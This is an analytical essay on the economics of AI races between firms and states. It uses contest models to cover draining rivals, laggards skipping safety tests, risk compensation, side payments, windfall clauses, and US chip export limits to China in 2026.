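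By contrast, a competitor can benefit from raising its rival's cost per unit of effort whether or not the rival ends up spending more. If the weak side's unit cost rises from 2 to 3, its spending falls from 22.2 to 18.75, and the strong side's net gain rises from 44.4 to 56.25. If the strong side's unit cost rises from 1 to 2, its spending rises to 25, and the weak side's net gain rises from 11.1 to 25.

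### Why an underdog that goes first usually holds back

Draining a rival this way, like pushing the leader to use more AI, works only if the rival sees the commitment before it chooses. But a weak side that can go first, and cares only about the prize and its own spending, holds back, as Dixit predicted for underdogs. It commits to an effort of 6.25 instead of 11.1, and the strong side responds by cutting its spending to 18.75. The weak side's chance of winning falls from a third to a quarter, but it saves enough money to raise its net gain from 11.1 to 12.5. The strong side's net gain also rises, to 56.25.

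If the strong side goes first, it commits to an effort of 50 and the weak side gives up. The strong side's net gain is 50, more than the 44.4 it gets when both choose at once but less than it gets when the weak side goes first. Both sides therefore prefer that the weak side go first. Baik and Shogren (1992) and, independently, Leininger found this in models where the two sides settle the order themselves. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) notes that Leininger also showed that the two sides then spend less in total than when they choose at once. In our example, the total falls from 44.4 to 31.25.

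Experiments partly support the theory. In Shogren and Baik's *Favorites and Underdogs* (1992), favourites who moved first committed to more effort than they would have chosen in a simultaneous contest, and underdogs often chose the best reply. The players used up significantly more of the prize than theory predicts for simultaneous choices. The experiment gave the first move to the favourite, so it didn't test whether underdogs would hold back if they moved first.

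A large, visible effort by an underdog that moves first therefore needs an explanation. The underdog may want to drain its rival, but it may also value the prize more than others think, or have lower costs.

### Did American arms programmes bankrupt the Soviet Union?

The best-known story about draining a rival is that the United States forced the Soviet Union into an arms race it couldn't afford. For the story to be true, American programmes must have made the Soviets spend more, the extra spending must have helped to bring down the Soviet state, and the United States must have intended to drain Soviet resources.

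The evidence of American intentions is mixed. Ekman reports that Robert McNamara, as Secretary of Defense, partly justified buying bombers in 1966 by the costs they would impose on the Soviet Union. Twenty years later, Caspar Weinberger made "competitive strategies", the approach that grew out of Marshall's work, a major theme of the Defense Department. But his successor, Frank Carlucci, told Congress that the objective was "not to bankrupt the Soviet Union or undermine its economy". He wanted to get more from American spending and influence how the Soviets divided theirs. Officials have reasons to soften such aims in public, but the aim Carlucci stated matches Marshall's original argument about diverting money.

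The programme also started late and achieved little inside the department. Andre writes that it had essentially stopped functioning by January 1989, less than three years after Weinberger announced it. Ekman quotes Andre's judgement that the Secretary never made a decision under it that was directly related to the long-term competition.

Figures on Soviet military spending give the story only limited support. The CIA (1981) estimated that spending had grown by about 4% a year for 15 years and expected this to continue until 1985. Weinberger told Congress that growth had been 5% a year for a decade. *Soviet arms budget stirs debate in US* (Kaplan, 1983) reported that CIA analysts had by then concluded that growth since 1979 was well below 5%.

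The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported that in 1986 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that Soviet arms growth had slowed in 1974 and put it at about 2% a year. The slowdown began well before the American build-up of the 1980s. Robert Gates of the CIA suggested that Soviet leaders in the mid-1970s may have thought the threat from abroad was manageable. If growth had jumped when Ronald Reagan began to spend more, these estimates should have shown some sign of it.

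Military spending was still a heavy burden on the Soviet economy. The two agencies thought the military's share of national output had risen from 12–14% in the early 1970s to 15–17% in the early 1980s, because the economy was growing more slowly than military spending. In another CIA estimate, the share was about 14%, roughly unchanged since 1965 and twice the American share. On either estimate, most of this burden predated the build-up.

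Nintil, a personal blog, puts the American build-up under Reagan at 62.5% from lowest to highest point and the Soviet build-up at about 12%. If the military took 16% of Soviet output, a 12% increase would have taken at most another 1.9% of output, a substantial cost but hardly enough to bankrupt a country by itself. In Tullock's contest between equals, the same American increase would have led the Soviets to cut their effort by about 8%, so even a small rise is more than that model predicts.

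All of these numbers are uncertain. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* explains that Soviet economic statistics were too scarce and flawed to rely on, so the agency had to build its own national accounts from handbooks, journals and newspapers. The figures also can't show what the Soviets would have spent without American pressure. If they would otherwise have cut the military's share of output from 16% to 12%, the pressure cost them 4% of output a year, even though spending never rose sharply.

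Air defence is the strongest evidence that the Soviet Union responded to American bombers. It fielded more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, many radars and guns, and at least 15 major types of aircraft against them. By one estimate, it spent $120 billion on the missiles alone. Ekman calculates that the United States spent about $128 billion buying its bombers and tankers, not counting modernisation, crews and bases. Neither total is complete, so we can't tell which side spent more. The Soviet air defence command was also powerful enough that it might have got much of its funding even without the American bombers.

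Unlike a competitor in Tullock's contest, who can drop out, a country can't easily leave its airspace undefended. When a weak side has little choice but to respond, a strong and efficient one can drain it by trying harder. The Soviet air-defence missiles also posed little threat to American cities, so spending on them left the Soviets less money for attack.

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile shield, is a weaker example. Ekman says it appears to have led Mikhail Gorbachev to admit that the Soviet Union could no longer afford to compete, but he also lists it as a case in which the Soviets appear to have acquiesced. If they gave up instead of building a rival system, SDI didn't drain their resources, though it may have discouraged them, as a strong side's extra effort does in the contest.

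The writers Ekman cites disagree about the result. Gordon Barrass thinks competitive strategy succeeded in the broad sense that the United States won the Cold War. John Battilega thinks the Pentagon's programme was probably effective while the Soviet Union lasted. Daniel Goure counts SDI as a success but concedes that it was not explicitly connected with the programme. Ekman thinks American strategy probably added to the hardships behind the Soviet collapse, but accepts that the root causes are open to debate.

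The disagreement is partly about what counts as a success. Barrass's broad claim could be true even if the Soviets spent nothing in response, whereas the claim that they overspent requires evidence that they responded. Ekman warns that writers tend to collect successes and often identify them only in retrospect. He quotes one writer who says that nobody has made a detailed study of the contest between bombers and air defences, particularly one that uses Russian sources.

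The strong claim that American military programmes bankrupted the Soviet Union is therefore doubtful. They probably raised some Soviet costs, especially in air defence, but the available figures don't show a large increase in total spending in response to Reagan.

### Draining a rival in AI

AI is a poor field in which to make a rival overspend. Marshall wanted to steer Soviet money away from whatever threatened the United States most. If a country fears its rival's AI, provoking the rival to spend more on AI steers money toward the threat. The spending is also less wasteful for the rival than building missiles it never uses, since AI can bring growth as well as capability.

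The shared risk makes this strategy even worse for the weak side. Suppose each unit of effort by either side adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and the weak side values its survival at 1,000, ten times the prize. If the weak side doubles its effort, total effort rises by 13.8 units, which adds an expected loss of about 14 to the 8.4 it already loses by doubling. It therefore gives up about 22 to make its rival spend 2.7 more.

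A competitor could instead raise the price of what AI developers need. Salop and Scheffman list labour, scarce natural resources and patentable innovations among the inputs a firm might use against its rivals. If a developer with 100 researchers raises their pay by $1 million each, and a rival with 300 has to match the offer, the raise costs the first $100 million and the second $300 million. A developer might make the same offer just to keep good researchers, so the raise alone isn't enough to establish its motive.

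Releasing a cheap model with open weights would tend to reduce a rival's income. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model on their own computers. If the free model is good enough, customers have less reason to pay for a better one. This is closer to predatory pricing than to raising rivals' costs, because it lowers the prices rivals can charge and benefits customers, at least at first. A developer with few paying customers has little to lose by doing this, so the usual objection to predatory pricing, that the predator loses more than its victim, doesn't apply to it.

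In Tullock's contest, suppose the weak side's release halves the value of the prize to the strong side and leaves it unchanged for the weak side. The strong side then cuts its spending from 22.2 to 12.5, the weak side raises its own to 25, and the two have equal chances of winning. The weak side's net gain rises from 11.1 to 25. It would still benefit if the release also reduced the prize's value to it by up to 32%. If the release halved the prize for both, each would spend half as much as before the release, and the weak side would be worse off.

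Releasing the free model succeeds here because the rival spends less, so it isn't a way to make a rival overspend. But if customers still paid well for clearly better models, the release could give the strong side a reason to spend more to stay ahead.

A developer might publish its weights to attract users, to get improvements from outside researchers or to build a reputation, and its rivals would lose the same income whatever its motive. Evidence that it meant to harm them would have to show that it accepted a cost it would have avoided if they had nothing to lose, or come from internal documents that recorded harming them as the reason. Public statements are weaker evidence, particularly from a dominant firm, which has reason to hide such a motive because, as Salop and Scheffman note, intent to monopolise can be part of an antitrust offence.

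Whatever the motive, a rival that loses income has less to spend on dangerous projects but also less to lose from them.

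## When the laggard cuts corners on safety

A developer that can't outspend the leader can still take more risk, either by betting on an unproven method or by skipping the tests and safeguards that slow it down. Either may be sensible for a competitor that would otherwise lose, but skipping safeguards is more likely to endanger other people.

### Gambling from behind

Suppose the leader reliably scores 10, the laggard reliably scores 8, and the higher score wins. The laggard always loses. If it switches to a risky method that still averages 8 but has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 4, it wins 31% of the time, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Even a worse method that averages 7 with the same standard deviation wins 23% of the time. The leader has no reason to take a similar risk, because switching to a method that averages 10 with a standard deviation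 of 4 would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 31% to 36%.

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader in an endless race picks the safe technology and the laggard picks the risky one. He describes this as the intuition from sports that the laggard has nothing to lose. In an earlier model of patent races, from *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a follower likewise tends to prefer the riskier of two paths that take the same effort on average. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* recommends maximising variability from a weak position and minimising it from a strong one, although an intermediate level is sometimes best.

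Cabral and Anderson's *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance* models players who control the spread of outcomes but not the average. In this model, patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. Under a further condition, both take risks while neither is far ahead, and one soon becomes dominant.

A laggard can also gamble by choosing a different method from the leader. Suppose the leader is half a step ahead, and each side has one chance to advance a full step. Method A works 60% of the time and method B 40%, and a method that works for one side works for the other. If both use the same method, the laggard can't overtake. If the leader uses A and the laggard uses B, the laggard wins when B works and A fails, which happens 16% of the time. The leader wants to copy the laggard's choice, so both have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the leader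 uses the better method 69% of the time and the laggard uses the worse one 69% of the time. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, finds that this motive makes the leader's advantage grow on average, because the laggard gives up expected progress to be different.

Laggards can also quit. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) analyses a contest in which each side pays to stay in and the leader may win at any moment. The laggard takes the risky option however low its average return, but drops out once it is too far behind. A bigger prize or lower costs keep the laggard in for longer. If the risky option is slightly better on average than the safe one, the leader also takes it when the laggard is close to quitting, hoping to force the laggard out.

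In these models, a failed gamble sets back only the side that took it. But an AI laggard that skips safeguards may cause a disaster that kills it along with others, so it can't ignore how bad the gamble is.

### When everyone shares the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are highly adversarial and the laggard is closer to the leader in capability, the laggard cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. The shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up.

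A small example shows how both results could arise, though the mechanism may differ from theirs. The payoffs are those of the 2013 race model: 1 for winning, 1 − e for losing, where e is enmity, and 0 for a disaster. While it is behind, the laggard can compete only by skipping tests, which causes a disaster for everyone with probability r. If there is no disaster, it wins with probability p. Gambling therefore yields

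(1 − r)(1 − e + pe),

and staying out yields 1 − e. The laggard gambles when

e > r/(r + p(1 − r)).

Suppose the risk r is 20%. A capable laggard with a 30% chance of winning competes if enmity is above 0.45, while a weak laggard with a 5% chance competes only if it is above 0.83. A laggard that has caught up needs fewer shortcuts, so suppose the risk falls to 5% and its chance of winning rises to 50%. It then competes if enmity is above about 0.1.

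| Laggard and enmity | Risk added while behind | Risk added once level |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, enmity 0.3 | none | 5% |
| Weak, enmity 0.6 | none | 5% |
| Capable, enmity 0.6 | 20% | 5% |

In the first two rows, catching up leads the laggard to enter the race. In the last row, the laggard was already racing, and catching up lets it do so more safely.

The example keeps the leader's safety fixed. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes less care when a rival is close, which would add to the risk in the last column. If this added more than 15 percentage points, catching up would no longer reduce the risk in the last row.

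When the countries are equally rich, Currie's race has no case like the last row, because the leader can always use enough AI to make overtaking unattractive. In the last row, the laggard gambles on a chance of winning, and the leader cannot deter it. A wide capability gap is therefore reassuring only if the laggard has little hope of winning or doesn't much mind losing.

### Why safer technology can raise the risk

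Suppose skipping tests carries a 40% risk of disaster. The capable laggard with enmity of 0.6 stays out, because it gambles only when the risk is below 31%. If researchers then halve the risk to 20%, the laggard gambles, and the total risk rises from zero to 20%. The laggard's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.46, but the leader's falls from 1 to 0.66. Reducing the risk to 4% instead would do much less harm.

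Economists call this risk compensation. When an activity becomes safer, people do more of it or do it less carefully. Stafford and colleagues find that risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer if competitors aren't yet deploying them.

Risk compensation can happen even without a rival. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that models a single AI laboratory, gives the example of aeroplanes. The risk per flight has fallen greatly since the Wright brothers' first prototypes, but if it hadn't, there would be fewer crashes because nobody would fly. The essay suggests that training AI with human feedback may have had a similar effect, by making models reliable enough for laboratories to feel comfortable releasing more capable ones.

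The laboratory in the essay faces almost the same choice as a country in Jones's model under log utility. The table applies Jones's stopping rule to a leader with no rival, at different hazards per year of AI use. The percentages are the total risk of catastrophe.

| Hazard | Preferred use, log utility | Preferred use, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none (0%) | none (0%) |
| 1% | 40 years (33%) | 4.5 years (4.4%) |
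| 0.5% | 140 years (50%) | 11.0 years (5.3%) |
| 0.1% | 940 years (61%) | 26.7 years (2.6%) |

Under log utility, which has no ceiling, each improvement in safety raises the total risk. With γ = 2, safety improvements raise the total risk at first but eventually reduce it. According to the essay, this second pattern is probably typical.

Whenever a reduction in the hazard leads the leader to use more AI, the leader gains, because it could have left its AI use unchanged. The losers are people who bear the risk without sharing in the growth.

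Competition strengthens the effect. With a capability gap of 1.8 and equally rich countries, halving the hazard from 1% to 0.5% raises AI use in Currie's race from 140 years to 338 and lowers the survival probability from 25% to 18%. (This assumes log utility and a shared frontier.)

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* gives less reason to expect a net increase in risk. In its model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but risk rises above its original level only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. The group thinks this combination is very unlikely in practice. The laggard above, by contrast, has a yes-or-no choice, so a modest improvement can move it from taking no risk to taking a large one.

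The group also concludes that safety improvements are most useful when developers are not safety-conscious, because such developers already push performance as far as they practically can and have little room to respond by taking more risk. By the same reasoning, cheap safeguards should help more with a laggard that already skips every test than with one that has held back out of caution.

People compensate more when they have more to gain from extra risk. Airline pilots gain little by flying recklessly, while a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. *Notes on risk compensation* reports especially strong evidence of compensation in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. A developer just behind its rival is more like the racing driver.

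### What rivals know about each other

A laggard acts on where it thinks it stands, which may be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the 2013 race model by letting luck affect the outcome. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety, but the chance that state 1 wins is now

e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performances, m is the decisiveness of the race and e is here the base of natural logarithms. A state that performs better by 0.2 wins 69% of the time when m is 4, 83% when m is 8 and 98% when m is 20.

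If both states know each other's capabilities, each reduces safety until the better chance of winning no longer justifies the extra danger. The next table shows the model's chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5, with the laggard's safety level in brackets (1 means full precautions).

| Capability gap | m = 4 | m = 8 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% (1.00) | 50% (0.50) | 80% (0.20) |
| 0.2 | 3% (0.91) | 43% (0.50) | 64% (0.25) |
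| 0.5 | 4% (0.82) | 11% (0.63) | 17% (0.49) |

In the most decisive race, a laggard that learns it is far behind takes more care, because even a large cut in safety probably wouldn't let it win. If it learns it is level, it cuts safety drastically. When luck matters more, at m = 4, the laggard instead takes less care the further behind it is. Total risk is still low in that case because the leader takes full precautions.

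Publishing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because a wide gap between competitors and a level race have opposite effects. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is usually safer than each state knowing only its own capability, except in highly decisive races. In one of their examples, with enmity of 0.9, openness becomes more dangerous once decisiveness (m) exceeds about 6. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the higher score always wins, so they studied only the most decisive case.

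Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster, for instance if both sides run dangerous tests. Each state's care protects everyone even if its rival wins, so each has a reason to leave the precautions to the other. If states don't know their capabilities, enmity is 0.5 and both sides' care affects safety equally, each takes a quarter less care than if only the winner's care mattered, unless full precautions are still worthwhile. A laggard that cuts corners can therefore make a race more dangerous even if it has almost no chance of winning.

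The historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues are suggestive but don't test their model. In 1957, the Soviet Union claimed without proof that it was mass-producing long-range missiles. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had 4. The researchers attribute the American build-up to the mistaken belief that the United States was behind. But that belief can't explain all of it, because the United States knew it was ahead when it went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

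The Space Race is their example of close rivals who could see each other's progress. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own four months later. They also point out that most countries without nuclear weapons, including technically able ones such as Argentina and Brazil, have chosen not to join a race in which everyone knows they are far behind. These cases show states speeding up or staying out, but not how much safety any of them gave up.

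### Behind or poor?

A laggard may take risks because it is behind, or because it is poor and values growth more. These motives can look alike from outside, but cases where only rank or only wealth changes help distinguish them. If a rich developer takes more risk after a rival overtakes it, its wealth can't be the reason. Similarly, rank can't explain why a laggard becomes more careful after a windfall that leaves it just as far behind.

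A laggard's behavior after overtaking can also help show why it took risks. A competitor that gambled only to win has good reason to become careful once it leads. A poor country may want to keep taking risks, because it still has growth to gain. One would also expect it to accept more risk than a rich country where it has no rival, such as in approving medicines or building dams, although weaker regulators could produce the same pattern.

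In the first example, the laggard accepted a method with a lower average score because only the higher score counted. In Jones's model, poverty alone doesn't justify such a gamble. People who value a year of life at a year's consumption or more refuse any risk of death that would lower average consumption, counting the dead as consuming nothing. So a developer that repeatedly chooses methods it expects to do worse on average is probably reacting to its rank.

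The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests the effect of rank most directly. Pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a higher immediate payoff, but they increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

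Neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions held up. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The odds of a player choosing unsafe development were 80–90% higher if their opponent had just chosen it. Players were also more likely to choose it when they were behind.

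The result about falling behind is the weaker of the two. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when first-round choices were excluded. For players who had just chosen unsafe development, being further ahead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely, if anything. The risk in the experiment was also private, so the results don't show whether people would be as willing to take risks that endangered everyone.

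According to the paper, direct evidence on competition and unsafe development is limited. Independent assessments of AI companies' safety practices could add to this evidence, but a ranking from a single date would be hard to interpret. A trailing company might have poor safety practices because it cut corners when it was behind, or because it is younger, has fewer staff or never cared much about safety.

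Comparing leaders and laggards at a single point in time can be misleading. In the experiment, winners made unsafe choices more often than losers on average, because unsafe choices helped them win. Comparing only the final leaders and laggards would therefore suggest that laggards were more careful, even though players took more risks when they fell behind. A better study would follow the same developers over time and check whether those whose position worsened then shortened their tests or released models with fewer safeguards, compared with developers whose position had not changed.

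## Payments, technology sharing and export limits

Payments, promises to share technology and export limits each act mainly on one reason a laggard might race. Payments make the laggard richer, so it should race less if it was racing because it is poor. Promises to share make defeat less harmful, so it should race less if it was racing because it fears defeat. Export limits put it further behind, so it should lose interest if it was racing in the hope of catching up. We can therefore test each measure by changing one number in the model of the race.

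Each test starts from an earlier case that assumes log utility and own-growth, in which the laggard has a quarter of the leader's consumption and the capability gap is 30. With enmity at 0.3, the leader has to use AI for 53.4 years instead of the 40 it prefers, which leaves a 59% chance of survival. If each person counts equally, the best amount is 46.9 years, so cutting use further, from 46.9 to 40 years, mainly benefits the leader.

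### Paying the laggard

If the leader gives the laggard enough to double its consumption permanently, with no conditions, AI use in the race falls to 46.4 years and the chance of survival rises to 63%. But if the two populations are equal, the gift costs the leader a quarter of its consumption, and the lower risk is worth only 6.4% of its consumption. The leader gains only if the laggard's population is no more than about a quarter of its own.

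A bargain is cheaper, because the leader pays only for restraint. If there were no race and the two countries only had to agree on one amount of AI use, the laggard would accept 40 years instead of its preferred 53.9 in return for 9.6% more consumption. This would cost the leader 2.4% of its own consumption, and the leader would give up as much as 8.4% for this agreement. Any payment between 2.4% and 8.4% of the leader's consumption would make both countries better off.

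The race leaves much less room for a deal. If the leader stops at 40, the laggard can overtake it. Deterring this takes a payment of 7.2% of the leader's consumption, and the leader would pay at most 7.9%. If the laggard could commit to not overtaking, a payment of 2.6% would leave it as well off as in the race. The other 4.6% or so is needed only because the laggard can't make that commitment.

Timing is another obstacle. If the laggard holds back before being paid, the leader will have won by the time payment is due and will no longer need to pay. If the leader pays first, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. The leader may not discover this until it is too late, because a data centre training a dangerous model can look much like one serving customers.

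*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) explains why paying a laggard in instalments not to race doesn't always help. Suppose a laggard that is 10 steps behind would give up without being paid, so the leader would stop paying then. A laggard that is 9 steps behind expects this and races while it still has a chance. The leader then has no reason to pay at 9 steps either, so the laggard races at 8, and so on back to the start.

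In their model, payments break down in this way when discoveries come quickly, because the laggard can then foresee when the payments will end. When discoveries are rare, the leader is likely to keep paying long enough that the laggard is willing to wait.

### Sharing the winner's gains

The leader can also promise to treat the loser better. Cutting enmity from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers AI use in the example to 43.7 years. If the leader does this by compensating the loser for two-thirds of its loss, it pays 5% of its consumption and is still slightly better off. The promise costs a fifth as much as the gift. It also reduces AI use by more because, unlike the gift, it makes losing more attractive without making the laggard richer if it wins.

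But the laggard has to believe the leader's promise to pay. If the laggard thinks there is only a 50% chance that the leader will pay, the leader has to use AI for 48.5 years and gains almost nothing by making the promise and keeping it.

Firms could make a similar promise through a windfall clause, the pledge to good causes mentioned earlier. Bova and colleagues work out when firms would want to sign one. Their answer depends largely on donation enmity, their measure of how bad it is for a firm to see the prize go to those causes. At 0, a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

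With μ = 2, as in the earlier table, the race is worth 0.58 on average to each of two firms that have enmity of 0.5 and don't yet know which of them is ahead. If they pledge the whole prize, neither has any reason to cut corners, so each gets 1 minus its donation enmity for certain. They should sign if donation enmity is below 0.42. With five firms, the race is worth only 0.33 to each, and the limit rises to 0.67. The clause is more attractive in a more dangerous race because the firms gain more from ending it.

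Firms that already know their positions may also sign. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety was 0.4. If donation enmity is 0.4, the leader does best by signing a clause that commits it to donate 71% of the prize. The leader then takes full precautions, which raises its expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.71 and the laggard's from 0.20 to 0.57. A leader far enough ahead to take full precautions anyway gains nothing by signing.

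A firm might also wait for others to sign and benefit from the safer race without pledging anything. Bova and colleagues solve this by having the clause take effect only if every competitor joins.

Making sure that the winner pays is harder. Bova and colleagues argue that the clause is credible because firms usually still prefer having it after they learn who is ahead. This gives firms a reason not to withdraw from it during the race, but it doesn't give the winner a reason to pay afterwards. They acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. A victorious state would be even harder to take to court. Since the money goes to good causes, a poor country would find defeat more bearable only if it expected to receive some of it.

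### Export limits

Currie advises the United States not to sell chips to China. In his second model, chip sales would reduce the extra price the follower pays for computing power, making it cheaper for the follower to overtake the leader.

If export limits widen the capability gap in our example from 30 to 40, AI use falls to 46.0 years, so the advice is sound as long as nothing else changes. But the limits might also make the laggard poorer or more hostile, or push it to develop its own chips and eventually narrow the gap.

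| Effect of the limits | AI use in the race | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 years | 59% |
| Gap widens to 40 | 46.0 years | 63% |
| Gap widens to 40, laggard's consumption halves | 52.9 years | 59% |
| Gap widens to 40, enmity rises to 0.45 | 53.3 years | 59% |
| Gap narrows to 20 | 63.9 years | 53% |

Poverty is the smallest of these worries, because the laggard's consumption would have to fall by about half to cancel the benefit, and a shortage of advanced chips is very unlikely to cause that. A rise in enmity from 0.3 to 0.45 would also cancel it, and is easier to imagine. Currie also recommends lowering enmity, so his two recommendations may conflict. When Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, China's Foreign Ministry threatened "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The threat shows annoyance,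 but we can't infer from it how China would expect the United States to treat China after winning the race.

The last row of the table is publicly disputed. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Congress that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry. Amodei wrote in January that China is determined to build that industry anyway, and that American chips give it "a big boost" in the meantime. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia would earn money from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

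Both could be partly right if export limits widen the gap for some years and narrow it later. We can't use Currie's models to find out, because the laggard's disadvantage is fixed in them.

### American chip exports in late 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and relaxed the rules in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the new conditions for the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff.

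The US government approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional committee figures reported in *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (The Straits Times, 2026). By May, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD had permission to buy 272,000 chips (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*).

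Many of the approved chips may never have reached China, because Beijing also restricted imports. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

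A day earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to stop Chinese companies from renting the computing power they couldn't buy. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere in the world, that would give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, and VOA puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on.

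Existing export limits have not fully worked. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang admitted to Congress in December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Congress is considering bills that would let it block export licences and would require advanced chips to carry location tracking, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

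### Why these figures do not measure the capability gap

Export figures are a poor measure of Δ, the capability gap in the model. The number of chips approved for export doesn't show how many arrived, or whether their owners use them to train new AI models or to serve customers.

Tests of AI models come closer to measuring Δ. Researchers can compare two countries' best models on the same tasks and count how many months one country takes to match the other's earlier score. But Δ is measured in units of AI use, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a month doesn't correspond to a fixed number of those units.

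Suppose we treated an eight-month delay as a Δ of two-thirds. The leader in our example would then need 590 years of AI use to deter the laggard, with a 0.3% chance of survival. This result is absurd, so we can't put a delay directly into the formula.

The risk of closing a gap also depends on how the laggard closes it. Copying published methods may add little danger, while skipping safety tests may add a lot, even if both save the same number of months. Tests of released models can understate the leader's advantage if the leader keeps its best models for internal use.

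### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager propose a trade in which the laggard gives up the most powerful AI technology and the leader shares other AI technologies. Their title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which offers a similar trade by helping countries with civilian nuclear technology and checking that they aren't building weapons.

In their model, two states accumulate ordinary AI discoveries, any of which may turn out to be the breakthrough that wins the race. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the other state an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, they go back to competing.

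When the leader shares its technology, the laggard gets it without paying for research, and the leader is certain to win. Accidents become rarer because only the leader experiments, and it shares only what it has tested. Since the gap between them doesn't widen, the laggard can still threaten to race if the leader stops sharing. Regular payments can break down because they don't preserve this threat.

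When the stakes are high, the bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, where winning the race gives a state a payoff of 1 per period and losing gives it −4, both states accept the bargain only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries, because sharing a discovery halves its value to the leader and the laggard is unlikely to catch up anyway.

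Lower stakes can make agreement impossible. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the laggard accepts the bargain at any gap, but the leader has too little to fear from a race and never shares.

This pattern requires ordinary discoveries to be frequent and moderately valuable, with only a small chance that any one of them is the breakthrough. If these discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard gives up without a deal, and if they are worth too much, no gap suits both sides. As an exception, the leader will still share with a very distant laggard whose accidents would be harmful enough.

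A technology-sharing agreement can work without perfect monitoring. A laggard that could do research in secret may still keep its promise not to if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely, because cheating means paying for research into discoveries the leader would otherwise share for free. If the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, the leader can share on a fixed schedule. But an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share when a transfer is due, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader is cheating.

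Unless the leader can be confident that the laggard will hold back, it should share technology that makes the laggard richer without helping it catch up in AI, such as better medicines or crops. In our example, if sharing narrows the gap from 30 to 25 and the laggard offers no restraint in return, AI use rises from 53.4 to 58.0 years. The laggard's consumption would have to rise by nearly 60% to offset this.

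The H200 sales resembled half of Stafford and Trager's bargain. The United States let China buy older technology, but the published conditions included no limits on China's AI research.

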